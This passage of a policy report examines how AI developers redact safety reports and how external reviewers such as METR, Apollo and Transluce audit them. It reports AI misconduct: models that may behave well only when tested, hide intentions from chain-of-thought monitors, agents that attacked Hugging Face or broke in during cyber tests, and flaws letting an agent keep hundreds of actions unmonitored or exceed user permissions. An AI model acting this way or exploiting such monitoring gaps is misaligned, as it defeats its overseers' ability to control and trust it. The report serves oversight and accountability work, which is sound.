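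At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic notes that employees with the full text can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. This is a real check, because the company would struggle to keep 200 people quiet about something serious. But outsiders would learn of an ordinary disagreement only if someone made it public.

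External reviewers get the full text, apart from anything that Anthropic has to withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They comment publicly on four points:

- how much Anthropic redacted, and what kind of material;
- whether they agree with the stated reasons;
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement between them and the company.

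Anthropic commits to an outside review of a safety report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company, make that judgment. If a model were dangerous only as a hacking tool, Anthropic could heavily redact a report on it without triggering a compulsory review. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review anyway.

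The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to marking what it leaves out of the system card released with a new model. Its redaction promises cover only risk reports, which come out every three to six months. thezvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risk out of the main dangers it assessed in August. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, so outsiders who want to examine that decision need the system card most.

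*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's promise to mark every redaction also relies on self-reporting, because only someone with both the redacted and unredacted versions can confirm that Anthropic kept it.

### Rules in California, New York and the EU

California has redaction rules that cover some system cards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card can serve as that report, and that the law's redaction rules then apply to it.

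Under those rules, as Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) summarises them, a developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe the character and justification of any redaction and keep the unredacted material for five years. Privacy isn't on the list, although a developer could often redact private information to comply with a privacy law.

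The developer only has to describe a redaction as far as the concerns behind it permit. This is sensible for unfixed flaws, but it lets a cautious or evasive company write very little, and nobody has to approve its decision before publication.

Retaining the full text means that if something goes wrong in 2028, an investigator could compare what a developer published in 2026 with what it had written internally. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that left out a finding without marking the omission, and thereby made the rest of the document misleading, might break that rule. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, advises companies to track redactions alongside model releases and incident reports. Such a record would make it much easier for a company to explain its decisions years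 later.

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due every quarter unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A bill analysis by the California Legislature describes them as confidential, so officials learn something about models that developers use only in-house, but the public knows little more than that the summaries are required.

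New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" and explicitly listed the privacy of employees and customers as one of the grounds. It also let state officials request a nearly unredacted copy of the developer's safety protocol. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law closely, including on redactions, so a developer should be able to use much the same document in both states.

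Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, regulators see more than the public does. The code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework and to a report on each of their riskiest models. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code.

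This arrangement is better than California's in one respect, because an official can compare the summary with the original without waiting for an investigation. It may be worse for ordinary readers, because the code doesn't require the summary to show where the developer removed something, and readers can't tell whether an official has made the comparison.

### Redactions that METR has reviewed

METR has compared the public and full versions of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. In the October 2025 pilot report, which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR received both versions of the pilot report in August 2025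 and commented on the redactions at Anthropic's request.

METR described Anthropic's redactions as relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for the redactions and thought that disclosing the passages would have brought the public little or no benefit. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be reasonably sure that the company hadn't altered the text elsewhere to conceal the same information.

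METR did ask for one change, a summary of some redacted material. Anthropic had redacted its reasons for thinking that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, but not the estimate itself. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in the algorithms.

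METR thought these redactions were appropriate, though it said they were the only ones that mattered to its assessment. Its agreement that the findings also apply to Opus 4.1 depends on the redacted information, and it could not directly verify the compute estimate, so readers who accept that conclusion are trusting METR and, in part, Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with almost the same explanation of its redactions. METR assessed a version from 3 March in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and counted five redacted passages, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

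METR broadly accepted the labels but found some of them inexact. One passage in the first group was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the other label, METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". The wording matters because a reader who has only the label could draw the wrong conclusion. "Public safety" suggests instructions that might hurt somebody, while "operational security" suggests a weakness in the company's own defences. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It didn't identify the passage, so readers can't press Anthropic about it.

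The review is at least as revealing about what Anthropic left out without a mark. METR put more than two dozen questions to the company, and some of the answers contained facts that weren't in the report:

- Anthropic had scanned the environments in which it trains the model for signs that they reward power-seeking. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, though staff did a basic check that these seemed no more worrying than the rest.
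- A test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than Anthropic reported.

Neither fact changed METR's overall conclusion. The second slightly reduced its worry about the model but made it think that other experiments in the report might also have undetected problems. METR said it hadn't reviewed whether the report should have included each piece of information that Anthropic shared privately. The favourable verdict on five redactions therefore covers only those passages. The public knows about these two omissions only because METR happened to mention them.

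A review of redactions cannot reveal what the developer itself has missed. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests had overlooked some files. They contained a fourth incident, in addition to the three that Anthropic had first disclosed. Casar had asked whether the company could affirm that those three were the only ones. Anthropic (2026) dates the fourth incident to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. The company published its sabotage report on that model a few weeks after the incident, without knowing about it. After finding the overlooked files, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

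### The redacted incident of August 2026

Anthropic's August risk report contains a more troubling redaction. According to The Next Web, the company removed its entire account of an incident, and the public knows the incident was important mainly because of a review written by Claude.

Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model disclosed that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and judged the draft candid and largely faithful. But it ranked the redacted incident among the most informative about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and wrote that "the public record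 is poorer for its absence".

Claude's other two criticisms concerned passages that Anthropic did publish. Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted repeated failures in a system meant to keep certain data out of training. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, these two would have been worth addressing in more detail. The Next Web reports no similar remark about the redaction.

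It isn't entirely clear who could read about the incident. The Next Web identifies only one reader, the instance of Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's policy, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees should also have received the unredacted report. A formal external reviewer would normally have received it too, but the trust had not requested a review. METR reviewed the section on misalignment. If it worked under the policy's usual terms, it should also have seen the account of the incident, unless the law prevented that.

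Claude's opinion is a weak independent check because Anthropic made the reviewer, wrote its instructions and chose what to publish. Claude may also have underestimated how easily an outsider could identify an affected company, or not have known of a legal reason to withhold information. But Anthropic gained nothing obvious by publishing a complaint about its own redaction, so the complaint is more believable than praise from Claude would be.

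The redaction matters because Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in the same report, from "very low" to "low", after senior staff had argued for both ratings. The redacted material may be some of the best evidence for deciding between them, and outsiders can't see it. That comes close to the policy's definition of a significantly redacted report. But Anthropic would have had to arrange a full external review only if one of its models had also passed the threshold for automating AI research.

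### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google tend to summarise sensitive findings instead of blacking them out. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model. It may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, and it doesn't promise to mark each instance.

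The summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's browser tests is typical. It was fairly informative, because someone with access to Sol could have disproved it by getting the model to produce a complete working exploit. But few people could try while only about 20 approved customers had access.

Google publishes model cards, which are usually shorter than Anthropic's system cards. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a separate report comparing the model with the danger thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. But in spring 2025, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model card. Users could at least try that model while they waited. If a restricted model's card were three weeks late, most outsiders would have neither the card nor the model.

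These differences make it misleading to compare companies by counting redactions. Readers of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report can see from its footnotes that material is missing in five places. A developer that left out the same five passages without marking them would appear more open. Any rule that penalises companies for visible redactions would encourage them to leave material out without saying so.

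### Two older ways to check a redaction

Governments have dealt with this problem for decades. In two well-known procedures, someone other than the author checks what the author wants to withhold.

The first comes from the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In the early 1970s a law professor, Robert Vaughn, asked for reports on how federal agencies managed their staff, and the government refused, claiming broadly that the law exempted them. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court objected that neither Vaughn nor the judge could test this claim, because only the government knew what was in the documents. The court required an itemised list, now known as a Vaughn index. For each withheld document or passage, the agency must name the exemption and explain why it applies. The requester can dispute individual items, and the judge can read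 the documents in private if the explanation isn't good enough.

Courts expect agencies to give specific reasons for withholding information. The US Department of Justice cites a 2018 ruling that an agency can win without a trial if its sworn statement justifies the withholding "with specific detail" and shows that the information logically falls within the exemption it claims. The label "intellectual property protection" on its own would probably fail that test. To pass, Anthropic would have to write something like "the proportions of different kinds of training data, which competitors could copy".

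For some records that agencies have to publish, the act also requires them to justify deletions fully in writing and to indicate the extent of each deletion, at the place where it was made if feasible. J. J. Keller's *Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings* includes an exception for cases where indicating the deletion would harm the interest that the exemption protects. A developer might have a similar case if a marked gap under a partner's name revealed that the partner had an unfixed flaw.

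The main weakness of a Vaughn index is that it normally comes late, after someone has requested the records, been refused and sued. Agencies can also fill it with stock phrases. Because the Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, nobody can use it to demand an index from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates new medicines for the EU, checks companies' redactions before it publishes their clinical trial reports. Companies submit these reports when they apply to sell a medicine, and the agency publishes many of them under a 2014 policy. The company first sends a version with its proposed commercial redactions marked but still legible, and a justification for each. Agency staff compare the justifications with the text and with what is already public, and reject those they find inadequate. The company can respond, and if it and the agency still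 disagree, it can ask an EU court to block publication. Companies must also explain how they anonymized patients' data.

The agency reported that it rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in the first year of publication. This suggests that companies ask for more secrecy than they need when they propose their own redactions, even when they know an expert will read the request, though it doesn't show that AI developers redact too much.

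Such checks take a lot of work. The medicines agency suspended most of this publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it gradually from 2023. AI developers release new models every few months, so a review that took half a year would often finish after the model was obsolete. A regulator could work faster by checking only the redactions that affect a report's conclusions, which the developer's log could help it find.

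### A specimen log entry

The finding and the restricted model in the following entry are invented. The entry itemises the reasons for withholding information, as a Vaughn index does, and adds an outside opinion and an end date.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place and length | Section 4.2, second paragraph; 160 words withheld |
| Content | One test in which the model attacked a copy of a widely used business product. The passage names the product and describes the flaw and the steps of the attack |
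| Ground | Public safety: the maker has confirmed the flaw but hasn't released a fix |
| What readers can know | The model completed the attack without human help in 3 of 20 attempts. The previous model failed in all 20 |
| Effect on the conclusion | Raises the estimate of the model's hacking ability. The developer would have restricted the model without this test |
| Who has read the full text | The safety team, the board, one external reviewer and a government testing body |
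| Reviewer's opinion | Agrees with the ground. Asked for the number of attempts, which the developer then added |
| Hash | A hash of the passage and a random string, published with the report |
| End of secrecy | 30 days after the fix. If there is no fix by 1 June 2027, the developer must give a new reason for continuing |
| Questions and objections | An address for them, and a promise to reply within 30 days |

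An attacker learns very little from this entry, because it doesn't narrow the search and anyone who follows the subject already knows that restricted models find flaws in widely used software. The wording still needs care. If the developer had written "network equipment" instead of "business product", and its public list of partners had only one maker of network equipment, as Project Glasswing's launch list did, an attacker could have guessed where to look.

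Readers learn what the model did, how often it succeeded, and how this compares with the previous model. They also learn that the decision to restrict the model didn't depend on the hidden test. The developer could be lying about any of this, but the external reviewer has read the redacted passage and would have to go along with the lie.

Without the random string, an attacker could try to guess a short hidden text by hashing thousands of likely sentences and looking for a match. If the text were a single number, such as an estimate of effective compute, this might take seconds. A long random string, which the developer reveals together with the passage, makes such guessing infeasible.

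Entries for some redactions would have to be much less detailed. A developer that wants to protect a training method may never be able to give an end date, and a description of an incident could identify the company it happened to. But a developer could fill in several of the fields without describing the hidden events. For the incident it removed in August, Anthropic could probably have stated its ground for the redaction, who had read the full account, and whether the incident had influenced the change from "very low" to "low".

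## Reviewers whom the developer lets in

Readers of a redacted report depend on someone who has seen the full version, and the developer usually chooses that person. Much of the outside scrutiny of frontier models in 2025 and 2026 came from a few small research organisations, above all METR, that developers had invited in. These reviewers see far more than the public does, on terms they negotiate with the developer.

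### How an invited review works

METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk describes the procedure in unusual detail. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report, including its proposed redactions, and let the team discuss it with staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions. The team also received a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4.

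After reading Anthropic's responses to its list of assumptions, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those responses, to catch any misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it completed only one interview before publishing, so this is weak evidence.

METR's follow-up questions achieved more, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of the text without dropping them, and monitors that read the text would then miss them. When METR asked for details that a member of the public would not have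 known to request, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts for two months. An early version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's text before publication. METR said it understood that the purpose was to check for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. It also said that Anthropic made no changes.

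Five terms largely decide what an invited review is worth:

1. Who sets the scope? Anthropic chose the subject by writing the report, though METR could ask about anything the argument depended on.
2. What can the reviewer see? METR's non-public evidence consisted of documents, written answers and conversations, so it mostly couldn't look things up for itself.
3. Whom can the reviewer question? METR could approach employees in private, which is generous by later standards, but ran out of time.
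4. Who controls publication? METR wrote its own conclusions, and Anthropic could object to confidential details.
5. Who pays? METR's account of the review mentions no fee. A reviewer who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be gentle, and even an unpaid one needs the developer's goodwill to get invited again.

None of these terms gives the reviewer a say in the release. Anthropic released Opus 4 three months before METR began its official review.

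### METR's verdicts on three Anthropic reports

The pilot report argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. It gave three main reasons: the model was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first reason, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

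METR had three significant reservations. First, a model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, so a clean chain of thought was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. Second, the model might recognise a test and behave well only while it was being tested. Third, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data, which depends on the company's own precautions. METR was not very worried about the first two, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much with them, but this is less reassuring for more capable models.

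In its review of the 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted whether Anthropic's tests could catch a model that knew it was being tested. This time it had another reason for doubt, because the tests had missed some minor bad behaviour, and METR suspected there might be more that nobody had found.

METR was much less satisfied with a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier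 research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

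Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review covering the changes it expected. METR published both reviews, told readers to rely on the first, and promised another if the final text differed in ways that mattered. It had done the same with the two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In the pilot, the public got only METR's opinion of a text that Anthropic had already corrected with METR's help. Publishing both reviews is better, because a developer that can privately fix its argument before the published review will look more careful than it was.

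Both of the 2026 verdicts relied partly on evidence from general release. METR said it would have been less confident about the sabotage report if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A restricted release provides much less of this evidence. If 50 partners use a model for two months and nobody publicly reports a problem, they may have had none, or they may have told only the developer. A reviewer would have to see the partners' incident reports before counting the lack of public reports as evidence, and neither of METR's 2026 reviews is known to have needed such reports.

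### Reviewers in OpenAI's offices

In summer 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. It is helpful that they disclosed this, but readers should treat sweeping statements about the full set of transcripts with some caution.

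METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August, had a narrower subject but gave the two researchers deeper access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. An escort accompanied them, and the computers OpenAI lent them never left the premises. They found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

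In exchange for this access, the reviewers accepted limits on what they could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. The disclosure terms were better in Anthropic's pilot, where METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction.

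Developers have a reason to want such control. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to their rivals. This worry grows as reviewers get more access, and a reviewer who negotiates access to the source code may well have to accept limits on what they write about it.

### The case for embedded assessors

Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its release and tested it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the nearly finished model come too late and cover too little. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release.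 The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers cannot learn about those by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Apollo proposed embedded assessors, external reviewers who work inside the developer for weeks or months under an agreement. It wanted them to have access equivalent to an employee's. By then Anthropic had pledged to admit evaluators on roughly those terms, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

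Ten days later OpenAI published its ideas about what assessors should do. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants them to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it is built from specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions that the argument assumes. The activities OpenAI lists range from training to "external deployment", which could include a restricted release. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

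### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first phase concentrates on models during training and internal use, so it doesn't cover external deployment, including which outsiders get a model and what they do with it.

Apollo has the largest of the projects whose size is public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

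- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls
- strong tests do not provoke them into trying
- models haven't tried it during internal use
- their reasoning would give them away if they did

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

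Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi remarked that this looks a lot like contract work, and noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but a company that might have become part of OpenAI makes more sense as an outside specialist than as a judge.

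OpenAI has some control over who takes part on both sides. It must approve each Transluce employee who participates, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also selects which of its own employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone OpenAI hasn't selected approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

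A company with secrets to protect can reasonably screen outside reviewers. It is harder to defend the company choosing which employees they interview, because it may leave out someone who knows about a problem. METR could contact Anthropic's employees privately in 2025, when the risk to the company's secrets was presumably similar.

**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for most of March. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If those records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

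The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer who misremembers or repeats a rumour. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and with a short list of approved employees it may soon guess who. An engineer who foresees this may not mention the monitor. OpenAI would then have nothing to decline, and the published report would show no sign of a problem.

**Redactions and withheld evidence.** OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions of Apollo's two public reports. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have the right to do this in the summer.

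Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

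Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can publish results only about released models. The announcement doesn't say whether a model counts as released when only approved partners can use it. If it doesn't, Transluce couldn't publish results about these restricted models, which the public can't test for itself.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce intends to follow it in early 2027 with an assessment that lasts about eight weeks and has broader access. METR spent about two months on Anthropic's pilot report, working mostly off-site.

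The table compares the four reviews whose terms are best documented.

| Review | Subject | What reviewers see | Whom they can question | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2025 | Anthropic's draft report on sabotage risk | The full draft, some internal documents, written answers | Staff on a shared channel, and employees in private | METR's own text, after Anthropic checked it for confidential details |
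| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | A broad summary. Reviewers can't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Four claims about subversion | Code, data, training records and models within an agreed scope | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports. Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
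| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety cases | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Its own report, on released models only. Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. She asked readers to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

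Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked his colleagues why that was necessary after Altman's public promise. thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The firings may have left them with a grudge, and may also make current employees careful about what they tell an assessor.

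OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

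The critics are right about the terms of access. Transluce, which has an incentive to keep a good relationship with OpenAI, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also criticised the company for giving each assessor different terms. These differences make it harder to build a common standard, although the assessors have different jobs and would need different access anyway.

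It is too early to say whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Given Transluce's plan for early 2027, OpenAI may see them the same way. The follow-up will be better evidence than anything either side has said so far, particularly if Transluce publishes the list of requests that OpenAI refused.

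thezvi pointed out a gap that broader access alone wouldn't close. None of the four projects has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could have every password in the company and still miss a broken commitment if the agreement only covers a training run.

Anthropic proposed the commitment and made its pledge before OpenAI did, but OpenAI has so far done more to carry it out. Anthropic is not publicly known to have named any embedded assessors or published their terms, though it had already let METR test part of its internal monitoring, much as OpenAI did in the summer. If Anthropic is still negotiating with assessors, they can cite OpenAI's published terms in those negotiations.

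### How much assurance these reviews provide

"Independent review" can mean a week of reading or a permanent office, and a developer may be tempted to make the first sound like the second. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework published in January 2026, sets out four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, to prevent this. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that *Frontier AI Auditing* has 47 co-authors and is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI.

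In an audit, as the framework defines it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information. Audits range from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and the public has to trust the developer less at each higher level. At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

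METR's pilot review belongs at the bottom of this scale, or perhaps just below it. METR worked for a limited time on one report, mostly from material that Anthropic supplied, and its only check against deception by staff was a single interview. The review of the Opus 4.6 report was similar. METR and Redwood had more direct access to the evidence at OpenAI, where they could read the code and attack the monitors, but they covered only one system for three weeks. Apollo's project is longer and covers earlier stages of training. It still has an end date and an agreed scope, and OpenAI chooses many of the witnesses, so it looks like a thorough AAL-1 review.

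None of these reviews comes close to AAL-4, the highest level, at which an auditor wouldn't have to rely on the developer's good intentions. A developer that wanted to hide something from Apollo could leave the relevant employee off the list or argue that the data was outside the scope, though there is no sign that OpenAI plans to do so.

Technical arrangements can also reduce how much an outside evaluator has to trust the developer. MINT describes a pilot in which Google could not see an evaluator's test prompts, which prevents a developer from training its next model to answer them. Google's researchers expected this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, both of which are important for models like Mythos.

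### The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

All the reviews so far depended on a developer choosing to invite a reviewer. Anthropic's policy is a partial exception, because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report even when the policy doesn't require one.

On paper, this power is useful because the trust reads the unredacted report and can notice problems. Its say in choosing the board also gives it some influence if Anthropic ignores the trust. It could also ask for a review of a heavily redacted report on a hacking model, even though the policy alone wouldn't require one.

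The trust gained the power in April 2026 and is not publicly known to have used it since. It didn't request a review of Anthropic's August report, though the report's redacted incident and contractor failures were good reasons for one. METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway, and the trust may have thought this was enough. But neither section covered the contractor failures, which the trust could have asked a reviewer to examine.

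The public doesn't know whether the trust considered requesting a review and decided against it. A short statement after each risk report on whether the trust had requested a review, and why, would reveal no secrets and would at least show that someone is making the decision. The review would still be of a risk report, so if the report contains little about how Anthropic picks its partners, the reviewer will have little to examine.

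### Partner selection and vendor environments

Judging by their published scopes, none of the invited reviews described here examined how a developer selects its partners or what happens in its vendors' computer systems. This is true of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports, the Hugging Face investigation, the test of OpenAI's monitoring and all four November agreements. METR did consider what a model might do to the organisations that use it, since the pilot report's nine routes to catastrophe include sabotage inside other AI developers and governments, but it had no reason to ask why those organisations had access.

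METR's planned review of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests at Irregular comes closest to being an exception. It would probably have to look at how Irregular set up its machines and what Anthropic had asked it to check.

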